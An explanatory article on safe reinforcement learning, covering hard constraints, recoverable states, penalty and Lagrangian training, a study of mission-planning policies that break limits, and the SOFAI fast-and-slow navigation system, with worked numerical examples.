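# Constraint violations by fast learned policies, and fallback to safer planners

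## Learned policies, planners and hard constraints

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that maps the current state of a system to an action in one quick step. Suppose such a policy drives a car along a straight road that ends at a cliff. It has learned to accelerate, because training rewarded it for getting further in less time. To stay on the road, the car has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing has gone wrong yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why a controller has to plan ahead to avoid both the edge and every state in which going over has become unavoidable.

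Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to keep a learned policy fast while preventing it from violating hard constraints. Much of their work pairs the policy with a second component that is slower or simpler, and easier to trust.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard way to describe a problem like the car's is as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the car, a state could be its position and speed, the actions could be accelerate, hold and brake, and the reward could be the distance covered. At each step, the controller observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.

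"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. Position alone is not enough here, because what happens next to a car ten metres from the edge depends on whether it is moving at walking pace or at 80 km/h.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away has a weight of about 0.005. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves that estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates settle, the policy is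 to take the action with the highest Q. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates Q instead. Other methods adjust a policy network directly.

Either way, nearly all the computation happens during training, and each decision afterwards takes one pass through the network. That pass doesn't simulate what the car will do next, so the decision reflects an action's consequences only as far as training has encoded them in the network's weights.

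A planner uses an environment model, which describes how states change after each action, to compare possible action sequences before acting. With three actions available at each step, there are 27 sequences three steps long and 59,049 sequences ten steps long. Practical planners skip most of these, but a deeper search still takes longer. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) study how a system can learn to switch between a policy and a planner. They give a plan of k steps a time penalty proportional to k, and give the policy's action no planning penalty. They still include a planner because a policy may do badly in states unlike those it trained on, whereas a planner tends to produce good actions across a wider range of states. This advantage depends on the quality of the model. Search time also matters because a car keeps moving while it plans, covering eleven metres in half a second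 at 80 km/h.

### Hard constraints and their weaker relatives

A hard constraint is a limit that must hold in every run, however much reward breaking it would bring. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write it as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0 at every step, where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The limit has to hold under every disturbance that can occur, including rare ones. A hard constraint can also apply to a running total, such as the fuel used on a trip. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list both versions, and in both the limit must hold with probability 1.

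Four other things often go by the name of "safety constraint":

- A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, and then leaves the policy free to trade one against the other.
- An expected-cost constraint keeps violations out of the reward and limits their average number or cost over many runs.
- A bound on the probability of violation limits the share of runs in which anything goes wrong.
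- A preference sets no limit at all. Alshiekh and colleagues count staying in lane and stopping at red lights as safety rules, and a quick, smooth ride as something the driver would like.

A made-up example shows how these differ. A car drives a cliff road in 20 steps, and its only constraint is to stay off the crumbling verge. Three policies each drive the road 100 times.

| Policy | Runs that touch the verge | Steps on the verge in each such run | Average steps on the verge per run | Average reward per run |
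|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.5 |

If these shares are the true long-run ones, an expected-cost constraint of 0.15 steps per run admits B and rejects C, although B breaks the limit in five times as many runs. A 5% bound on the probability of violation admits C and rejects B. Only A meets the hard constraint. With a penalty of 5 for each step on the verge, A still scores 8, C drops to 8.5 and B to 9.5, so training would favour B. It would still favour B over A until the penalty passed 20, or 200 if B touched the verge in only one run of 100. Rarer violations need larger penalties to rule them out, and no single penalty works for every road. If the verge were merely bumpy, keeping off it would be a preference, and B's two extra points might well justify driving on it.

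A policy's true violation rate is unknown in practice, and 100 test runs without a violation do not show that it obeys a hard constraint. A policy that breaks the limit in 3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. Test runs can show that a policy violates a hard constraint, but support for the claim that it obeys one has to come from reasoning about an environment model.

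The expected-cost constraint implies the probability bound, but not the reverse. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violation in a run is never larger than the expected number of violations. Holding the average to 0.05 steps on the verge therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 5%, but it would also reject C, which has a violation rate of 2%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to turn a probability bound into a cost that ordinary algorithms can handle. For a bound of 5% over 20 steps, each unsafe step adds 0.9975 to the cost, each safe step subtracts 0.0025, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Discounting loosens the guarantee slightly because late violations count for less.

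"With high probability" can be misread in two ways. First, the probability may apply to each step, as in Brunke and colleagues' work, or to the whole run, as in the 5% bound above. A policy that is safe with probability 99% at each of 20 independent steps breaks the limit in about 18% of runs. Second, the probability may be over the randomness of learning, as in the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the policy meets a constraint on expected cost, but the paper states that a single run may still exceed the limit.

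*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid, because hard constraints require an accurate model and make the system more cautious than necessary. A softer constraint is enough for a brief overshoot in speed that the controller can correct.

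### Recoverable states

The cliff is harder to handle than the verge because once the car reaches the edge, it is far too late to act. A small example shows how early the car must respond. Suppose the road has cells 0 to 9, with the drop at cell 10, and the car's speed is the number of cells it covers per step, up to 5. At each step the car first raises its speed by one, keeps it the same or lowers it by one, and then moves.

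At speed 4, the car travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells under full braking. If it starts braking in cell 3, it stops in cell 9, the last cell of road. If it starts in cell 4, it passes through cells 7 and 9 and then goes over the edge.

A safety check that looks only at the next state would not prevent this failure. With the car in cell 3 at speed 4, holding speed leads to cell 7, which is still road, so the check allows it. In cell 7 at speed 4, even full braking ends in cell 10, so a violation is now unavoidable. The check rejects every action there, but it never rejected one while a better one was available.

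The check should have tested whether the next state is recoverable, meaning that some available behaviour from that state still avoids every future violation. Cell 3 at speed 4 is recoverable but cell 4 at speed 4 is not, although both are on the road. In this example, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead of it, so at speed 5 it needs ten, and the danger zone grows much faster than the speed. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a real-world case in which a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb will hit it however hard it brakes, while the same car a kilometre away has many ways to avoid it.

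*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The engineer lists only the violations, and the system's dynamics determine which other states are irrecoverable. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) illustrates this with a fast car on a slippery surface. On ice, the car has to brake earlier, even though the rule hasn't changed. Finding the last safe braking point requires a model of the environment, which can be used, for instance, to work backwards from the violations.

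The terminology is inconsistent. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls every state short of failure "safe", including those from which failure is unavoidable, and uses "viable" for the recoverable ones. Thomas and colleagues call only recoverable states "safe". A claim that a system "stays in safe states" can therefore mean two different things.

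A recoverable state always offers at least one action that leads to another recoverable state, so a controller that starts in a recoverable state and takes only such actions never breaks the limit. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) base their account of hard guarantees in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* on this inductive argument. The argument requires that the system start in a recoverable state and that the model cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do.

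The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose the brake fails to respond in 1% of steps. From cell 3 at speed 4, the car must brake successfully four times in a row, because a single failure sends it over, so the risk is 3.9% even with the best possible driving. Eisele and colleagues allow for this risk with a tolerance δ. They call a state viable if some policy avoids failure over a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The car's state in this example is viable with δ at 5% but not at 1%.

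*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) also describes a stricter version, which treats the environment as an opponent and counts a state as dangerous if that opponent could force a violation. Under this version, if the brake can fail any number of times, every moving car on this road is in a dangerous state. Road traffic has the same problem because another driver can always cause a crash. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often settle for "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable violations that others cause.

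How far ahead does a controller have to look? For a car, Thomas and colleagues answer that the time it takes to stop is enough. They also show that this delay determines how large a penalty must be. In their set-up a violation ends the run's progress and brings a reward of −C at every step from then on. If a violation follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable, the best policy always avoids it provided that

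C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. On the ten-cell road, with one point per cell covered and γ = 0.9, rewards run from 0 to 5 and H is 4, so C must exceed about 2.6. For a vehicle with the same rewards that could be doomed for 30 steps before the crash, C must exceed 113.

So a finite penalty can in principle replace a hard constraint. But the result assumes an environment without randomness, and it applies to the best possible policy, which training only approximates. The penalty could be raised further as a precaution, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients make the training signal noisier and can leave the policy overly cautious. Koenighofer and colleagues stress that a policy trained with penalties comes with no guarantee, even after it has stopped learning.

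### Remedies, and how to measure them

Engineers therefore tend to leave the policy as it is and add safeguards around it. A shield checks each action against an environment model and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Fallback hands control from the learned policy to a planner or to a backup controller, a simple, trusted controller that might only brake to a halt. Escalation means deciding, while the system runs, to call a slower planner instead of accepting the policy's action. Labiosa and Hanna base this decision on an uncertainty score computed from several networks trained for the same task. These categories can overlap, since a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a command from a backup controller is also a fallback.

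Three quantities show whether such an arrangement is worth using: violations, reward and computing time per decision. Studies usually report violations as a violation rate, the share of runs in which at least one constraint is broken. Some count violations per run instead, and the two measures can differ a lot. For example, policy C on the cliff road has a violation rate of 2% but an average of 0.2 violations per run. Reward matters because a policy that keeps the car parked would avoid the cliff but never reach the destination. Computing time matters because the car in cell 3 has only one step in which to start braking, so a check that takes two steps would finish too late.

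## A mission planner trained for reward that broke its limits in 44% of tests

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained seven reinforcement-learning algorithms to plan simulated air missions and counted how often the policies broke three limits. At least 90% of the crewed aircraft had to survive, every survivor had to land with at least 15% of its fuel, and none could enter closed airspace. Each mission had four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one broke the first limit.

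This mission planner is a learned policy, even though its job is planning. A neural network reads a description of the mission and picks one of 8,640 complete plans in a single step, without simulating any of them. In some of these plans, the aircraft never set out.

The researchers trained each algorithm on 8,000 missions, split equally among five scenarios. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 200 new missions per scenario, for 3,000 tests per algorithm. Because survival and fuel depend partly on chance in the simulator, they set the acceptable violation rate at 5% instead of zero.

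One of the seven was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. PPO trained on reward alone and earned the highest reward, 0.686, compared with 0.340 for standing down. It also broke a limit in 1,325 of its 3,000 tests (44%).

### Two contexts and a 5% limit

A limit of 5% can apply to the average over all situations or to each situation separately. Bagci and colleagues explain the difference with an invented decision that comes up equally often in two contexts, A and B. Three options exist in both:

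- A risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time.
- A cautious plan earns 0.8. It never breaks a limit in A but does so 10% of the time in B.
- Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit.

| Limit | Choice in A | Choice in B | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risky | Risky | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0% | 10% | 0.80 |
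| 5% in each context | Cautious | Cautious or defer, half each | 0% | 5% | 0.675 |
| 5% for every plan used | Cautious | Defer | 0% | 0% | 0.55 |

When the limit applies to the average, the cautious plan is the best choice in both contexts. Its overall violation rate is exactly 5%, but every violation occurs in B, where the rate is twice the acceptable one. The average also depends on how often each context comes up. If B made up 80% of the decisions, the same choices would break a limit 8% of the time.

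If every plan has to meet the limit, the policy can only defer in B, and the mean reward drops from 0.80 to 0.55. The drop is half as large if the policy may choose at random in B, with equal probability, between the cautious plan and deferring.

### Seven learners compared

Four of the algorithms apply the 5% limit to the average over all scenarios (an expected-cost constraint). PPO-Lagrangian uses a penalty and adjusts its weight during training. A masked variant also rules out plans whose main route crosses closed airspace, which a computer can check before the flight. CPO and FOCOPS limit how far each update can move the policy and use the estimated cost to guide the update. The researchers included these two because *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations-research problems, had found methods of this family the most stable. A fifth algorithm, ASCPO, limits an upper estimate of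 the cost instead of its mean.

The researchers designed HardNet-PPO to limit the violation rate in each scenario. It lets PPO choose only from a "certified set" of plans. Five small neural networks, trained on the missions flown so far, predict each plan's chance of a violation. A plan enters the set if it passes the airspace check and the highest of the five predictions is at most 5%. Standing down is always in the set. The policy network's final layer, called HardNet, gives every plan outside the set a probability of zero.

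The algorithm would learn nothing about uncertified plans if it flew only certified ones, so it also tries uncertified plans as long as violations stay below about 5% of the missions flown in a given scenario. After a violation, it suspends these trials for about 20 missions. It flies only certified plans in the last 2,000 training missions and uses the results to set the final threshold for each scenario. In one scenario, 21 of 400 such missions broke a limit, and the algorithm lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.3%.

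"Certified" is a strong word for a set that rests on learned predictions. Bagci and colleagues state that it is not a formal guarantee.

A trained policy assigns a probability to every plan, so the table gives two violation rates for each algorithm. The "top plan" is the most probable one, which a planning tool would recommend. "Sampled" plans are drawn at random according to those probabilities, as if the tool were offering alternatives. The last column gives the highest rate for any one policy in any one scenario.

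| Algorithm | Mean reward (top plan) | Missions deferred (top plan) | Violation rate, top plan | Violation rate, sampled | Worst scenario, top plan / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.686 | 0% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 100% / 99.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.581 | 27% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 5% / 31.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, masked | 0.570 | 20% | 6.8% | 7.9% | 76.5% / 74% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 47% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% / 21.5% |
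| CPO | 0.497 | 55% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17% / 19.5% |
| ASCPO | 0.349 | 95% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 10% / 39% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 26% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% / 3% |

Two policies behaved like the cautious plan in the example, and each broke limits in only one of its five scenarios. One CPO policy broke a limit in 17% of its tests in that scenario and 3.4% of its tests overall. One masked PPO-Lagrangian policy broke a limit in 19.5% of its tests in its scenario and 3.9% overall.

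HardNet-PPO was the only algorithm whose measured violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario and for every seed, for both top plans and sampled plans. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS matched this for top plans only. HardNet-PPO also caused the fewest violations during training, in about 4% of its missions, compared with 7% to 18% for the four expected-cost learners and 35% to 54% for PPO. Its reward was about the same as that of the two PPO-Lagrangian versions, with differences much smaller than the spread between seeds.

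These results come from three training runs per algorithm in one simulator, so they are fairly weak evidence about the algorithms in general. The expected-cost learners also had not finished learning after 8,000 missions, so longer training might close some of the gaps.

### Fifty-nine clean trials

The constrained learners lost reward mainly when they did not fly effective missions. HardNet-PPO flew effective missions in ten of the 15 combinations of scenario and seed. In those ten, it earned a reward of 0.690, compared with 0.692 for PPO, and had 16 violations in 2,000 tests, compared with 733 for PPO.

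Nearly all the lost reward came from two scenarios, both of which contained good plans. PPO found an effective plan with no violations in 3 of its 6 runs on those scenarios. Excluding ASCPO, which hardly learned at all, the constrained learners found such a plan in 3 of 30 runs and stood down in 23.

One obstacle is the number of trials needed to show that a plan is safe enough. A plan that breaks a limit 5% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a violation, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. A riskier plan is less likely to do so. It therefore takes 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 5%. If one trial ends in a violation, the number of trials needed rises to 93.

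HardNet-PPO has the same shortage of data, although it does not wait for 59 trials before certifying a plan. In one of the two difficult scenarios, it sent the aircraft past the point of commitment in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploratory missions under two of the seeds, and 55 and 54 of those ended in a violation. Under the third seed, it came across the safe plan and later flew 397 missions without a violation. PPO reached safe plans in that scenario only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions broke a limit. HardNet-PPO cannot go through such a phase because each violation suspends its exploration.

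A learner that never gathers the evidence ends up deferring. In the two-context example, it would defer in both contexts and earn 0.30 with no violations, even though the cautious plan was safe in context A. Its violation count would be the same if no acceptable plan existed. In the mission tests, a rule that always stood down had no violations in 1,000 missions.

Bagci and colleagues therefore want studies to report deferrals and mission results alongside violation rates. Mission results are needed as well as deferrals because, in one scenario, a HardNet-PPO policy achieved nothing even though it flew all 200 test missions and broke no limit.

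### Why training for reward leaves violations

The reward in the mission study accounted for aircraft survival but did not account for closed airspace or a minimum fuel reserve. Subtracting a penalty for each violation helps but may not eliminate them, for several reasons.

A policy that maximizes expected reward will risk a violation when the expected penalty is smaller than the reward lost by avoiding the risk. Suppose a robot crosses a grid where each move subtracts 4 from its reward and each violation subtracts 50. The direct route runs beside forbidden cells for twelve steps, and at each step the robot has a 1.25% chance of slipping into the forbidden cell, after which it carries on. The expected penalty for slipping is 12 × 0.0125 × 50 = 7.5. A detour that stays clear of the forbidden cells takes two extra moves, which subtract 8. The best policy therefore takes the direct route and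 breaks the limit in 1 − 0.9875¹² ≈ 14% of trips.

A penalty above 53.3 would make the detour the better choice on this grid. In general, if a detour of d extra moves avoids k risky steps, the policy takes it only when the penalty exceeds 320 × d/k. If the two-move detour avoided just one risky step, the penalty would have to exceed 640. No finite penalty is high enough for every layout, because some layouts need longer detours. With a penalty of 10,000, for example, a 32-move detour around one risky step reduces the reward by 128, which is more than the expected penalty of 125 for taking that step.

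Large penalties also cause problems in practice. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of eight penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000. In a simulated driving task called CarGoal, none of them reduced violations without clearly reducing reward.

Training also maximises an average, so a disaster counts only in proportion to its probability, and a policy that does well in common situations can score highly while failing in a rare one. One of the masked PPO-Lagrangian policies recommended the same plan in all five mission scenarios. That plan broke no limits in four scenarios, but in the fifth it broke a limit in 153 of 200 tests.

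A policy also has to try actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them, and some of this randomness remains when training stops. At the end of training, CPO's policies were spread as widely as a random choice among roughly 800 to 1,200 plans. Leftover exploration is probably part of the reason PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate was higher for sampled plans (5.8%) than for top plans (0.4%). Always using the top plan removes this source of violations, but it doesn't help if the top plan is itself unsafe.

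The policy also has little data about rare states. A state that comes up once in 1,000 runs appears about eight times in 8,000. If an action there leads to a violation 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that eight tries will produce no violations. Until a violation happens, the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the policy learns from that state. The network has to extrapolate from other states, and it may ignore details that matter. In 72 of the 105 combinations of policy and mission scenario, the policy recommended the same plan for all 200 test missions, although the layout changed from mission to mission.

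Finally, conditions after training may differ from those during training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms on controlling blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke them with new patients.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts an upper bound on this effect. If conditions shift by a distance δ, the probability of a violation is at most α + Lδ, where α is the probability before the shift and L measures how sensitive violations are to the change. The bound assumes that small changes in conditions have small effects, and it is useful only if L is known.

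### Which violations would better training remove?

Better training can remove violations caused by leftover exploration or poorly learned states, but not those that the reward makes worthwhile. Even if the robot on the grid had learned perfectly, it would still slip in 14% of trips.

In a rough breakdown based on the results of Bagci and colleagues, 1,000 of PPO's 1,325 violations were entries into closed airspace, in two scenarios. In the first, the plans that crossed the closed airspace received rewards of 0.692 to 0.704, while the best violation-free plan from any algorithm received 0.674. In the second, they received about 0.71, compared with 0.693. Because these violations earned more reward, more training on the same reward would probably not have removed them.

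The other 325 violations were aircraft losses in three scenarios. In each scenario, another run found a plan that earned more reward and broke the limits less often. One policy accounted for 192 of the losses. Its plan earned a reward of 0.539, while PPO with the other two seeds found violation-free plans that earned 0.705 and 0.709 in the same scenario. The reward already favoured the safer plans, but PPO failed to find one with this seed.

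By this count, about three quarters of the violations increased the planner's reward and the rest were mistakes. The split is approximate because nobody knows the best possible plan in each scenario.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The designer usually has an acceptable level of violations in mind, but the penalty affects the actual level only indirectly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes fixed penalties a poor default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their examples, finding a penalty that removed half of a neural network's connections took seven complete training runs.

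Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty while the policy learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost, d the limit on that cost and λ the penalty weight. The policy changes so as to increase this quantity, and λ changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

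On the grid, λ can replace the fixed penalty of 50. Each slip counts as 1 toward the limit, which is an average of 0.05 slips per trip. The direct route averages 12 × 0.0125 = 0.15 slips. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the policy adapts fully to λ in every round of training.

For the first six rounds, the robot takes the direct route, and λ climbs by 10 per round to 60. This is above the break-even value of 53.3, so the policy switches to the detour. With no slips, λ drops by 5 per round, to 55 and then to 50, which is below break-even, so the policy switches back to the direct route. One round on that route raises λ to 60 again, and the cycle repeats. From then on, the robot takes the direct route in one round out of three and averages exactly 0.05 slips per trip.

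The method has met the limit without anyone having to guess the penalty. But depending on when training stops, the final policy either enters a forbidden cell in 14% of trips or never does. A real policy changes more gradually and might settle on a mixture, taking the direct route on a random third of trips. It would then meet the limit on average but still enter a forbidden cell in about 5% of trips.

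The guarantee cannot be stronger than this because λ is updated using only J_C, an average that doesn't show which runs or contexts the cost came from. In the two-context example, λ would stop rising once the overall rate reached 5%, even though the rate in B was 10%.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the penalty weight tends to oscillate and overshoot, which causes violations during training. They reduced these swings by also making the weight respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

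Adjusting the penalty is still clearly better than fixing it in advance. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for Lagrangian training, 15 hit it.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They called a policy safe if its average cost per run stayed below 25.

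| Algorithm | Share of the 24 settings in which it was safe | Settings in which it was safe and earned the most reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises its penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

The fixed penalty was enough for 88% of the tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest, as one would expect if a penalty that works in one layout fails in another. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most reliably, but it often gave up a lot of reward to do so.

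"Safe" has a weak meaning in this comparison. If each step above a speed limit cost 1, a policy could speed for 24 steps in every run and still count as safe. Final results also don't show whether an algorithm exceeded the cost limit during training. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, every constrained algorithm in a comparison of four finished within the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training.

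Tighter limits reduce reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit for PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 15, reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods with a limit of zero trained unstably and earned little reward. With d = 0, every violation raises the weight λ, which can never come back down because J_C cannot be negative.

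Other forms of constrained training can reach low violation rates. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% on two simulated robot tasks, with rewards close to the best of the competing methods. However, these rates were measured in simulation and don't guarantee safety. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) similarly notes that Lagrangian methods can balance safety and reward well, given enough training and tuning, but don't guarantee safety during or after training.

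### Is a large enough penalty sufficient?

The penalties in these examples may have been too small, and theory partly supports this explanation. Thomas and colleagues found a finite penalty that is large enough for systems like the car on the cliff road, which have no randomness. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) also considers systems without randomness, and proves that with any penalty above some threshold, the best policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because a policy that never fails never incurs it.

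This is compatible with the grid example, where the detour carries no risk and so each layout has a finite penalty that is large enough. Designers may struggle to set that penalty because the threshold differs between layouts and may be far larger than the ordinary rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise finds that the necessary penalty depends on the size of the environment. In a satellite example from Massiani and colleagues, the reward was at most 1 per step, but a safe optimum required a penalty of 111.

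Replacing the threshold with a penalty of a million can stop the robot from doing anything useful, because every useful action may carry some risk. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 100 and the only route includes one step with a 1.25% chance of a violation. The expected penalty for that step is 12,500, so the best policy is to stay at home. That is right if the constraint is hard, but not if the operator accepts violations in 5% of trips.

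No smaller penalty reliably produces the accepted rate either. On the original grid, the best policy always takes the direct route when the penalty is below 53.3 and never takes it when the penalty is higher. At exactly 53.3, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including those that break the limit far too often. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with their own example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk. Methods that enforce a limit on probability while the system runs address this case more directly.

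Neural networks add a further problem, because learning that one state is dangerous also changes the network's estimates for similar states that are safe. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough then, and they warn that a very large one may hamper exploration. The mission learners may have had a similar problem. Bagci and colleagues suspect that early violations drove the expected-cost learners back to standing down before they could find the safe plans.

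To calculate the threshold, an engineer would need to know how the system behaves after each action and how long it can take to fail. An engineer who knows this effectively has a model of the environment and can use it to check the policy's actions directly, as a shield does.

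## A grid navigator that calls a slower solver when it distrusts the fast one

Escalation uses extra computation only when a learned policy's action is doubtful. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) combines a fast solver that learns from experience, a slow solver that deliberates over each move, and a "metacognitive" module that chooses between them. The design borrows from Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking, in which intuition handles routine decisions and slower reasoning handles difficult ones. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested SOFAI on a grid navigation task in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, October 2025).

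### The grid and the fast solver

The navigator has to get from a start cell to a goal cell, and it can move in up to eight directions from each cell, including diagonally. Constraints apply to eighteen randomly chosen cells, four of the eight directions, and cells of certain colours, so a single move can break several constraints at once. Each move has a 10% chance of ending in a different cell from the intended one.

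As in the earlier grid example, each move subtracts 4 from the reward and each violation subtracts 50. Reaching the goal adds 10. No part of the system guarantees that it will avoid violations.

The fast solver is a simple learned policy that records earlier moves and the rewards that followed, then picks the move with the highest expected total reward. It picks at random in a cell it has never visited. The researchers built five versions, which make 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their moves at random. They ran each version for 500 trajectories on each of ten random grids.

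### A slow solver that weighs length against constraints

The slow solver uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose between options with competing merits. It gives each available move two Q-values from Q-learning, one for the constrained grid and one for the same grid without the constraints. The second favours short routes. The solver then uses one Q-value at a time, switching between them at random, to build up a preference for each move until one preference reaches a threshold.

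In symbols, the preferences change according to

P(t+1) = S·P(t) + C·M·W(t+1),

where M holds the scores and W selects the attribute under consideration. C compares each move with the average of the others. S carries over most of the previous preference and subtracts a little for similar options.

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with the example of a student who weighs taste against health at lunch. The same numbers can describe three moves on a grid. Suppose a shortcut scores 5 for shortness and 1 for constraints, a detour scores 1 and 5, and a third move scores 2 and 3. If the solver considers shortness first, it subtracts the average shortness score of the other two moves from each move's own. The shortcut gets 5 − (1 + 2)/2 = 3.5, the detour gets −2.5 and the third move gets −1. With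 a threshold of 3, the solver takes the shortcut immediately.

With a threshold of 6, the solver continues. If it considers constraints next, the preferences become 0.15 for the shortcut, 0.79 for the detour and −0.82 for the third move, which puts the detour ahead. Whether the solver chooses the violation in this cell therefore depends on the threshold and on the random order of attention.

How likely the solver is to consider each attribute depends on how the current trajectory's length compares with the usual length at that cell. When the trajectory is already longer than usual, the solver is more likely to consider length and less likely to consider constraints.

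The slow solver isn't a planner in the usual sense, because it never simulates a sequence of moves. It relies on values learned earlier on the constrained grid, so it starts with information about the constraints that the fast solver has to collect through its own violations. Its lower violation count may be due as much to this prior information as to deliberation. The published tables don't include a policy that takes the move with the highest Q-value on the constrained grid, which would be a useful comparison because it needs no deliberation.

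### One decision, step by step

The fast solver always proposes a move first, and the module then decides whether to call the slow solver. One of the module's settings is risk aversion, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when mistakes matter more.

Suppose risk aversion is 0.8 and the navigator has made four moves and committed one violation, for a reward of −66. The fast solver proposes a fifth move with a confidence of 0.9.

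1. **Trust.** The module takes the lower of two numbers: the fast solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. If that share is 75%, trust is 0.75.
2. **First test.** The module accepts the proposed move unless the reward so far is below 0.95 times the average reward at this cell, or trust is no higher than risk aversion. If the average is −40, the cut-off is −38. The reward of −66 is below it, and 0.75 is below 0.8. Either result would be enough to continue.
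3. **Time.** The module divides the slow solver's expected time by the time remaining. With 30 of 120 milliseconds, the cost is 0.25. If the cost were above 1, the module would accept the fast solver's move.
4. **Exploration.** Occasionally the module chooses between the solvers by a coin toss, which gives it experience with both. This happens less often as risk aversion rises, and never when it is 1. Suppose it doesn't happen here.
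5. **Gain against cost.** The module calls the slow solver if the expected gain in reward is at least the cost minus a "reflection" term. If it expects −35 from the slow solver and −55 from the proposed move, the gain is 20. With a reflection term of 0.1, the gain only has to reach 0.15, so the slow solver chooses the move.

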